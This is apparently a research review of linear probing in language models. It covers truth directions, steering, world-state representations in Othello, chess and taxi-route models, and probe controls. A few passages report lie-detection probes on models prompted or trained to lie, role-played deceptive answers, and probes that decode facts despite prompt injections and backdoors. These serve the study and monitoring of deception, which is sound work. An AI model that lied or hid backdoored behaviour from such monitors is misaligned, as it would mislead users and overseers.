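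Training a probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P, the truth direction that reverses under negation, and leaves the general truth direction t_G. Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from balanced data in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. After they averaged out differences unrelated to truth, two principal components explained more than 60% of the remaining variation, compared with about 10% of the variation in the raw activations. Adding German sentences and statements with "and" or "or" did not produce an important third component.

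Even after the researchers removed these two directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Each topic seems to have its own features that happen to correlate with truth.

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in every model they examined, from 7 to 27 billion parameters and across the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. A general truth direction (t_G) evidently doesn't require 70 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, true statements separated from false ones in the same direction along t_G for both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, which PCA plots of Llama-2 had shown only at 70B. The methods differ, since Bürger and colleagues used labels to find t_G and PCA does not. Llama-3 was also trained on much more text than Llama-2, which may have partly made up for the 8B model's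 smaller size.

### Why the most accurate probe can have the wrong direction

Logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features, and this matters a great deal once researchers use the direction to change a model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark's case for the difference in means starts from an activation that contains truth and one other feature:

x = τ·t + s·f

Here t is the truth direction, f is the direction of the other feature, and s is its strength. If s has the same average for true and false statements, it cancels when the mean for false statements is subtracted from the mean for true ones. The difference in means is then 2t, which lies exactly along the truth direction even if t and f overlap.

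To see what the tilt does, take t = (2, 0), f = (1, 1), and let s be either 3 or −3:

| | s = 3 | s = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| True | (5, 3) | (−1, −3) |
| False | (1, 3) | (−5, −3) |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so the difference in means is (4, 0). This direction classifies poorly because the other feature interferes, ranking the false statement at (1, 3) above the true one at (−1, −3). Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which separates the statements perfectly, with both true ones scoring 2 and both false ones scoring −2. These scores are unaffected by f because (1, −1) is perpendicular to it.

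To turn the false statement at (1, 3) into a true one, we can add the difference in means, which gives (5, 3), the position of the matching true statement. We can instead move along the logistic direction until the score rises from −2 to 2. This adds (2, −2) and gives (3, 1). The probe now classifies the statement as true, but the step has also changed the other feature from 3 to 1. In a real model, this could change the topic or style of the sentence along with its truth.

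Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if both classes have the same average activation. In the example, erasing the first direction by setting the first number to zero makes the averages equal, which removes all linear information about truth. Erasing the direction (1, −1) instead would leave the averages different.

When the test statements resemble the training data, a correction gives the difference in means the accuracy of logistic regression. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, the corrected probe uses the weights

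Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the true and the false statements. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this same direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same Σ. They used the correction only for test statements from the training dataset, because other datasets vary in other ways.

Bürger and colleagues' results show the trade-off. On new topics in the familiar format, logistic regression classified 95% of statements correctly and the difference in means 92%. They then had Llama-3-8B play roles, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and ran the same probes on its replies. Logistic regression's accuracy fell to 79% on the clear lies and truthful answers, while the difference in means stayed at 90%. A probe built on t_G, with a cut-off adjusted for polarity, reached 94%.

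The difference in means is also limited, because it cancels another feature only if that feature is unrelated to truth. In a dataset of affirmative city statements, a statement is true exactly when its city and country belong together, so no method can separate truth from that match without different training sentences.

### Transfer between datasets

Marks and Tegmark next trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others, in all three sizes of Llama-2. Transfer improved with model size. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on both kinds of numerical comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with every fitting method they used. Statements about numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common except that they can be true or false, so this is good evidence for a shared direction.

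Larger models are better at judging whether statements are true, but probes trained on them won't necessarily transfer better between topics. A model could classify every statement correctly and still represent truth along a separate direction for each topic.

Training data also had a large effect. Adding negated city statements raised average accuracy on the other datasets, mainly because the probes classified negated Spanish statements more accurately. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although neither kind resembles most of the test sentences. The probing method mattered mainly in the smallest model, where difference in means did worse than logistic regression. The two methods performed about equally well in the two larger models.

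These results come from three models, all in the Llama-2 family. They support the claim that a probe trained on one kind of statement is more useful in a larger Llama-2 model. They don't show how much the model itself relies on the probe's direction.

### Shifting the truth direction

To test this, Marks and Tegmark gave the 13B and 70B models two labelled examples, then a statement about a Spanish translation to label as "TRUE" or "FALSE". While the model processed the statement, they added or subtracted a probe's direction in the activations at the end of the statement. They scaled each direction so that adding it would change the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one.

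Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. For false statements pushed towards true, the normalised indirect effect is

(D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, a shift that raises D for false statements to −0.4 has an effect of 0.25. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The formula for the opposite shift is analogous.

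| Probe trained on | Method | False to true, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 13B | True to false, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
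| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

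The 13B model clearly responds to a truth direction, but logistic regression misses it. With logistic regression probes trained on city statements, the false-to-true effect rises from 0.13 in the 13B model to 0.55 in the 70B model, which on its own would suggest that the larger model relies on truth far more. The difference in means, trained on the same statements, gives 0.77 for the 13B model and 0.58 for the 70B model.

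The other training sets give similar results. Averaged over the four sets of true and false statements, the false-to-true effect of logistic regression rises from 0.20 to 0.58, while that of the difference in means rises only from 0.65 to 0.68. This small rise comes entirely from the probes trained on both kinds of comparison; the effect falls with the other three sets. When true statements are pushed towards false, the effect of the difference in means rises more, from 0.80 to 0.97, but again mostly with the probes trained on both kinds of comparison.

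The biggest change with size is therefore in how well logistic regression finds a direction that works. This may be because truth overlaps less with other features in the larger model. Logistic regression would then tilt its direction away from those features less, and the two methods should agree more. That would make the larger model easier to probe with a standard tool, but it would not mean that truth affects its answers more.

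The last rows of the table also complicate the comparison, because the difference in means between probable and improbable text pushes false statements towards "TRUE" about as strongly as the truth directions do. All the interventions used affirmative Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so the false-to-true results don't separate truth from probability. Pushing true statements towards false separates them more clearly in the 70B model, where the truth directions have effects between 0.89 and 1.03 and the probability direction has an effect of 0.27 or 0.46, depending on the method.

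The two models may also store whether a statement is true at different positions. In the 70B model, Marks and Tegmark found a summary at the end of the sentence for city statements but not for the Spanish translations they used here. Shifting the same position may therefore not test the same thing in both models. The table also covers only two sizes, neither of them 7B, so it can't establish a trend.

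### Newer model families

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the size comparison on eight models from Llama-2 and Llama-3.1. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions.

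Within each family, the larger model did better. But Llama-3.1-8B, which is barely larger than Llama-2-7B, did as well as Llama-2-13B, so one generation of progress in training helped as much on this test as nearly doubling the number of parameters. Bao and colleagues attribute the trend to general capability, which they judged from standard benchmarks.

Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe only had to rank negated statements slightly better than chance. In the formula above, this roughly means that t_G is longer than t_P. A model that fails this test can still have a general truth direction, since Bürger and colleagues found one in several 7B models by training on affirmative and negated statements together. Bao and colleagues argue that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models. Their results fit equally well with the more modest claim that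 in capable models general truth is strong enough to dominate even when the training sentences contain no "not".

Bao and colleagues also argue that Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the probe for a shortcoming of the language model. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, Bao and colleagues' four probing methods, including a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, all gave nearly the same results. Yet Levinstein and Herrmann's classifier failed on a model more than twice the size of Llama-2-13B. That model belonged to an earlier generation, and they probed only layers 52 to 60 of 60, whereas Bao and colleagues probed layers in the first half of each model. Azaria and Mitchell had suspected that the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token, and they got their best results for OPT-6.7B at layer 20 of 32.

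As a control, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained new probes on statements about animals. These probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model. The separation in the trained model therefore cannot come from the probes alone, at least for a model of this width and a dataset this small.

The share of facts a model can produce may matter more than its size. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examines fourteen small models from six families and compares a full linear probe with a single axis calculated from pairs of nearly identical sentences, one true and one false. The full probe's advantage is smaller in models that can produce more of the facts, so truth is closer to a single direction in those models. Larger models can usually produce more facts, so one would expect a cleaner direction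 in them, but a study of small models can't confirm this.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) covers Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and leaves open whether its results hold for larger models or for models trained to reason at length before they answer. A lie-detection report from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, covers a much wider range of sizes, with 31 open-weight models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Activation probes detected prompted lies better in more capable models, but did much worse on models that researchers had trained to lie.

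## Can the state of a game or story be read from a model, and does size help?

The world state is the set of facts that hold at a given point in a text or game and that later events can change. A model has to work these facts out from what has happened so far, because it can't recall them from its training data. The facts are often unstated, as when someone takes the key from a chest that held nothing else and the reader has to infer that the chest is now empty. Researchers began with board games, where the rules fix the state exactly and a program can label every position.

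### A model trained only on moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. A player must place a disc so that at least one of the opponent's discs lies in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The discs in between then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer with 8 layers and a hidden width of 512, on the move lists of 20 million random legal Othello games. Its 60 tokens stand for the squares where players can place a disc (the four central squares hold discs from the start). A token such as C5 names only the square. The model's input doesn't include the disc's colour, the captures or the state of the board.

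The model's first choice for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. Memorising games can't explain this improvement, because when Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of four possible first moves, its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer. They got about 27% wrong on a copy of the model with random weights, so training the model had made little difference to their accuracy. Probes that were small neural networks got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained model, but at least 25% on the random copy. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not linearly.

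### Black and white, or mine and yours

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation in the same model by changing the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and the accuracy of the best linear probe rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

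Square D4 shows why. It starts with a black disc, and Black moves first. In the table, the letter gives the row and the number the column:

| Moves so far | Next to play | Disc on D4 | Owner of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | White | Black | Yours |
| C5, E6 | Black | Black | Mine |
| C5, C4 | Black | White | Yours |
| C5, C4, B3 | White | White | Mine |

The disc on D4 is white in the last two rows because White's move to C4 captures it. Suppose the first number in the activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the second is +1 if Black plays next and −1 if White does. The positions with a black disc are then at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and those with a white disc are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No weighted sum can separate these two pairs, for the same reason as in the invented sentences containing "not". The first number gives the owner directly, but the colour is the product of the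 two numbers, which a non-linear probe can compute.

In hindsight, storing discs as the model's own and the opponent's suits the game. The rules treat both players alike, so the model can use one procedure to find captures for either. People think of the discs as black and white, and Nanda and colleagues see this case as a warning against projecting such preconceptions onto a model.

The choice of labels also matters when comparing models of different sizes. Labelling pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of by colour raised probe accuracy by almost 25 percentage points without any change to the model. If colour probes did better on a larger Othello model, the reason might be that the larger model also computes colour, while the smaller one represents the board just as well in terms of "mine" and "yours".

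### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, both teams altered the activations so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the model's top N moves with the N legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations in many small steps, guided by their non-linear probe. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues just added the linear probe's direction p, multiplied by a constant α, at each layer:

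x′ = x + α·p

Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. These results are much stronger than finding that answers get worse when a city's activation is disturbed, because each edit should lead to a specific new set of moves, and the model produces nearly all of them.

The model doesn't always need the complete board, though. From about the 30th move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the board still changed the moves in this half of the game, which suggests that the model uses both the shortcut and the board.

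Researchers who tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT in 2024 found evidence that it computes the board state with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. Their best guess was that the model has nothing more general, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside the rules. Probe accuracy can't settle this, because a large set of specific rules can produce the same board state as a general algorithm.

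In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples. The features were very similar across models. The result therefore doesn't depend on one small network, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in design.

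### Chess at two sizes

Othello-GPT learned from random games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a second version on about 112,000 games between people. Its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even non-linear probes misclassified at least 9.4% of board squares. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this version was trained on too few games, and used 16 million human chess games to train two models that process written moves one character at a time.

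The smaller model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. Both have a hidden width of 512, so their probes have the same number of weights. A better score on the larger model therefore can't come from a bigger probe.

| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Squares the probe classifies correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| The same, for a model with random weights | 75.0% | 74.7% |
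| Players the probe correctly classifies as strong or weak | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Legal moves after an edit that removes a piece | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| Legal moves on the same boards without the edit | 41.0% | 40.5% |
| Games won against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program | 46% | 64% |

For the edits, Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the written game unchanged. A move counted as legal if the rules would allow it with that piece gone.

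The larger model does better on every measure. Its probe reads 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 99.1% for the smaller model, which cuts the share of misread squares by more than half, from 0.9% to 0.4%. A board has 64 squares, so if errors were independent, the probe would read 0.991⁶⁴ ≈ 56% of complete boards correctly in the smaller model and 0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 77% in the larger one. These figures are rough because real errors probably cluster in difficult positions, but they show that a small gain in accuracy per square can mean a much larger gain in complete boards read correctly.

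Adding a direction for playing strength also helped the larger model more. In games that began with 20 random moves, it raised the smaller model's win rate from 15.7% to 31.3% and the larger model's from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the larger model may have more unused ability.

The comparison is clean, but it includes only one model of each size, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training. Probe accuracy for the board peaks at layer 6 in the smaller model, while the larger one doesn't reach a similar level until layer 12.

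*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that leaving out blank squares and the starting position lowered a chess probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed pieces and false alarms, only from 0.99 to 0.98. Including them could have inflated the score, because most squares on a chessboard are either empty or hold the piece that started there.

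It is less clear for chess than for Othello which labels work best. The same paper notes that earlier linear probes worked for "mine" and "yours" but not for white and black. Yet *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used fixed colours and reached accuracies comparable to Karvonen's, on different chess models and at their last layer. Different models may therefore represent the same game in different formats.

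### A known location on an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that a model can pass the usual tests without having a coherent world model. One such test checks whether a model's moves are legal, but legal moves can be easy to produce. Suppose two players fill a Connect Four board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random, with no memory of the game, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the column it picks is rarely full.

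One study trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on a map with randomly altered distances, and some from random walks. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal. A linear probe on the last layer could also identify the current intersection, out of more than 4,000, at least 91% of the time.

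Vafa and colleagues added two tests of the models' output. The first, called compression, uses two different routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both routes, so the model should accept the same ones. The second, called distinction, uses two routes that lead to different situations, and the model should recognise the continuations that are possible in only one of them.

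| Training routes | Intersections the probe identifies | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probe and the compression test can give different results because the probe detects only what the activations for all routes to an intersection have in common. The model's next step depends on the whole activation, which may still differ according to how the taxi got there.

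Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from routes generated by the random-walk model. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and crossing above others. Occasional random errors in the routes don't explain this, because routes from the true map with errors added at the same rate gave a far better reconstruction.

The flaws also matter when a journey is disrupted. The model trained on shortest routes normally completed 99% of journeys validly. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones cut this to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk model still completed 97% with half of its turns replaced. The random-walk and altered-distance models both have 1.5 billion parameters, so their training routes, not their size, explain the gap between them. Random walks take the taxi to many places that an efficient route would skip, which probably teaches the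 model more of the map.

### Beakers, keys and occupations

Othello-GPT is trained only on Othello games, but a general language model has to track whatever a text is about. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for the state of simple stories in BART and T5, two early transformers that process the whole input before generating any output. One set of texts, Alchemy, consists of instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. The other comes from TextWorld, which generates text adventures with rooms, doors and keys.

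For Alchemy, they averaged the activations over the words that first describe a beaker, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". The probe had to name the beaker's contents at the end of the text, after all the instructions. This is possible because in BART and T5 the activations for early words can also depend on later ones. To turn each possible answer φ into a list of numbers e(φ), the researchers ran it through the same model as a sentence. The probe multiplies the beaker's activation x by a fitted matrix W and picks the answer with the highest score

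e(φ)·(Wx)

The table gives the percentage of single objects, and of complete states, that a probe got entirely right:

| | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, complete state | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, complete state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

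The scores for single beakers are less impressive than they look, because ignoring the instructions and repeating the initial contents gives the right answer 62.7% of the time. Kim and Schuster later re-examined the results and attributed most of the reported accuracy to such trivial cases, according to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026). Complete states are a better test. On these, the trained models clearly beat the baselines, though T5 gets only one Alchemy state in seven right.

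An intervention showed that the models use some of this information. Li, Nye and Andreas took a text in which someone empties the first beaker and replaced the activations for the second beaker with those from a text in which someone empties the second. After this swap, 75% of T5's next instructions made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with at most 38% without it. For BART, the figures were 58% and 20%. But *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), which judged language models by their predictions, got less favourable results than the probing studies and concluded that the models either don't capture the state or don't use it.

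When a story has several characters, a probe must also match each fact to the right person. Listing the words present isn't enough, because "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist" contains the same names and occupations as a text with the jobs swapped. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) first use probes to identify names and properties at single tokens. They then compare the tokens within a small part of the activation space, the binding subspace, where "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist". The output is a list of propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

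These probes, trained on simple template sentences, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations of the same facts. The decoded propositions remained correct in three situations where the model's answers misrepresented the text: prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input), backdoors (trained responses to a secret trigger) and gender bias. With gender bias, for example, a model might answer that Laura is the nurse while its activations still bind "nurse" to Greg. This is promising for monitoring, although facts like these don't change as the text goes on.

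### One box at a time

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts in which the contents of boxes change. Each text describes what is in seven boxes, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". They fitted two kinds of linear probe to the activation of the final "the". One predicted which of the seven boxes holds a given object, and the other predicted whether the object is in Box 1.

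In CodeLlama-13B, a model specialised in code, the probes for Box 1 reached almost 90% accuracy on the objects that the text mentions, compared with about 50% for guessing. The probes for all boxes stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The researchers also couldn't decode the updated contents of a box from the instruction that changed them. They ran the probes on Llama-3.1-70B too. They concluded that language models gather the relevant facts from the earlier text all at once when the question arrives, rather than updating a world state as they read.

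This differs from Othello-GPT, whose activations contain the whole board after almost every move. The difference is probably because Othello-GPT has to predict legal moves anywhere on the board after every token, whereas a model reading about boxes can use attention to look back later. If so, there is no particular reason to expect a larger model to keep a complete state that a probe could find, even if it answers more questions correctly.

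The shortcut can lead to wrong answers. Tang and colleagues found that the models handle "remove" by tagging the object, and the tag suppresses it as an answer everywhere, not just for the box in question. This should cause errors whenever a removed object still counts as an answer somewhere else. The researchers predicted several kinds of failure from this mechanism, confirmed them in the models' answers, and partly fixed them by cancelling the tag.

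### What is known about size

There is little direct evidence on whether size helps. The clearest comparison of state probes is between Karvonen's two chess models, the larger of which has only 50 million parameters. No one seems to have fitted the same state probe to several sizes of one language model family, as was done with Llama-2 for places and dates.

The evidence that larger models give better answers is stronger. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short stories in which people carry up to four objects between up to four places, and compared the probabilities models assigned to the right and wrong final location of an object. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose at every step in size, from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. People scored 79.3% on a similar test, and Pythia reached human level at 410 million parameters. OLMo 2, another open family, also improved up to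 13 billion parameters, but its 32-billion-parameter model did worse. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B made hardly any errors, even on the most complicated stories. Replacing the names of familiar objects with invented words made little difference, so the models weren't just guessing where such objects usually are.

Earlier tests with boxes had suggested that tracking requires much larger models. Drożdż and Heilbron cite results in which models trained on ordinary text failed completely, even with 175 billion parameters, while success required at least 7 billion parameters and a lot of training on code. The size at which tracking "emerges" therefore depends heavily on how natural the text is and what the model is asked.

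Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. Llama-3's 70-billion-parameter version solved 98% of the puzzles, compared with 85% for the 8-billion version, and distinction rose from 0.23 to 0.57. Compression rose only from 0.18 to 0.25, which is within the margin of error. Qwen 1.5's compression rose from 0.21 to 0.53 between its 72-billion and 110-billion versions, but its distinction didn't improve. GPT-4 solved every puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it accepted the same further statements after both sets only 21% of the time.

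## How much of the improvement comes from the measurement?

When a probe does better on Llama-2-70B than on Llama-2-7B, the larger model may contain more information about the concept, or it may hold the same information in a form that a linear probe can extract more easily. But the improvement may have little to do with the concept. The larger model's activations are twice as long, so the probe has twice as many weights to fit. Researchers may also have probed one of the models at an unsuitable layer. In comparisons across model families, the models have also learned from different text. Experiments can distinguish most of these explanations because they would lead to different results.

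### Splitting points in many dimensions

A probe on an activation of length d has d weights and a constant, which makes d + 1 adjustable numbers. Suppose it should give +1 for each true statement and −1 for each false one. With n statements, it has to satisfy n equations:

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, n

If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, these equations have a solution for every choice of labels. General position means here that no point lies on a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that the others determine. In two dimensions, a line can therefore split any three points that don't lie on one line, however they are labelled. It can't always split four, as the invented sentences with "not" showed.

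Marks and Tegmark's set of Spanish translations has 354 statements. Fitting a linear probe to them in Llama-2-70B means solving 354 equations with 8,193 unknowns, so a perfect probe exists for each of the 2³⁵⁴ (about 10¹⁰⁶) ways to label the statements. Nearly all of these labellings have nothing to do with truth. A probe on Llama-2-7B has 4,097 unknowns, also far more than 354, so perfect training accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models.

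This is why researchers test probes on statements they didn't use for fitting. A probe fitted to labels chosen by coin toss will get about half of the new statements right, while a probe that has found a truth direction will still classify them accurately.

Even with unseen test data, the number of probe weights can affect the score. Gurnee and Tegmark trained on about 31,700 world places, or 7.7 per probe weight for the 7B model and 3.9 for the 70B model. They acknowledge that probes of this size can memorise a lot. The extra weights can raise the test score if the extra dimensions contain something useful, or lower it if they mostly fit chance patterns, so we can't know in advance which way they bias the score.

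A probe's score can also mislead if the test words appeared in its training data, or if it was trained on too few words. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of its experiment in which a probe had to name the most frequent letter of a word. With a pool of only about 100 words, the probe on Qwen3-8B scored 1.000 when the same words could appear in the training and test data. When the test words were new, it scored 0.358, barely above the 0.309 for always giving the most common answer. This score was misleadingly low because the probe had only about 26 training words in each round. With a pool of 6,000 words, it scored 0.845 on new words, compared with 0.256 for always giving the most common answer.

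### Doubling an activation and shrinking one

Godey and colleagues tested whether larger models place cities more accurately only because their activations are wider. They joined each activation to a copy of itself, which doubled its width without adding information, and fitted the probes again. The scores got slightly worse for every model they tested, and they concluded that width alone did not explain the improvement.

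That may be true, but this control can't show it. A probe on the doubled activation has weights u for the first copy and v for the second, and it computes

u·x + v·x = (u + v)·x

An ordinary probe with weights w = u + v gives the same answer, so the doubled activation allows the same linear functions as before. The points still lie in a d-dimensional space, and the probe can't split them in any new way.

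Only the ridge penalty changes. It is smallest when w is split equally between the two copies, which gives λ(‖w/2‖² + ‖w/2‖²) = λ‖w‖²/2. Duplicating the activation is therefore the same as halving λ. If the researchers kept λ fixed, the weaker penalty could explain the slightly lower scores. If they had chosen the best λ each time, the scores should not have changed.

A valid test of width has to change the number of independent directions the probe can use. Gurnee and Tegmark did this by reducing each activation to its k largest principal components. This gave the probe k weights per coordinate for every model size, 100 to 1,000 times fewer than before. As k increased, the probe predicted the order of the places correctly (from south to north, for example) much sooner than it predicted their coordinates. They concluded that space and time are prominent enough to appear in the top dozen components,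 and that the probe needs its other weights to convert the model's coordinates into degrees and years.

If probes limited to a fixed number k of principal components still improve with model size, that improvement can't come from extra probe weights. But an improvement that disappears at a fixed k didn't necessarily come from extra weights, because principal components are chosen for how much they vary, not for their relevance to the concept. The first few components mostly separated the different kinds of item in each list. A larger model might represent location just as well but have larger differences of other kinds, which would push location out of its top components.

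Another way to control for width is to compare two measurements within the same model. Acharya and colleagues did this in 16 open models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They ran one probe on a word's own tokens in a sentence that asks nothing about it, and another on the last token of a question about the word, such as what its last letter is. In each model, both probes had the same number of weights. The researchers compared both with the best prediction from simple properties of the word, such as its length.

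Only the probe on the question improved reliably with size. For the most frequent letter, its score had a correlation of 0.72 with the log of the parameter count, compared with −0.05 for the probe on the word itself. For the last letter, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.47, but the 0.47 was not statistically significant. If longer activations were enough to raise a probe's score, both probes should have improved. The improvement also appeared only in the later layers, although the activations are just as long in the early ones.

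### Probing for random labels

A control task measures how much a probe can learn without any help from the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 that is built from recurrent networks. The real task was to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 tags for its part of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help here, and the probe has to memorise the tags word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones:

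| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| ELMo's word vectors in an untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural network learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. The linear probe was almost as accurate on the real tags but much worse at memorising the random ones.

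The comparison of layers is more relevant to model size. The probe on layer 1 has higher accuracy but lower selectivity than the probe on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the layer 1 probe relies more on recognising individual words, because that layer is closer to the input. Two models of different sizes can differ in the same way. If a larger model makes words easier to recognise, a probe may improve on both real and random labels.

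The method needs adapting to the datasets used for larger models. Most place names occur only once in the world list, so a probe could not learn a random position for each name and apply it to new ones. Instead, one could move each country, with its cities, to a random spot on the globe and refit the probe. A probe that relied on clean country labels would do equally well on the scrambled map. If the probe did better on the real map, and this advantage grew with model size, that would be better evidence of geometry than R² alone.

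*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task with random labels is too unlike real language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by memorising the vocabulary and guessing the most common tag for unknown words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score measures the probe alone. Its own probe, which works by prompting the model, reached 74.48% on random tags, although other tests had indicated that it learned little by itself. If the probe does learn little by itself, part of the control score comes from the model, and selectivity could fall in a larger model just because that model distinguishes words better.

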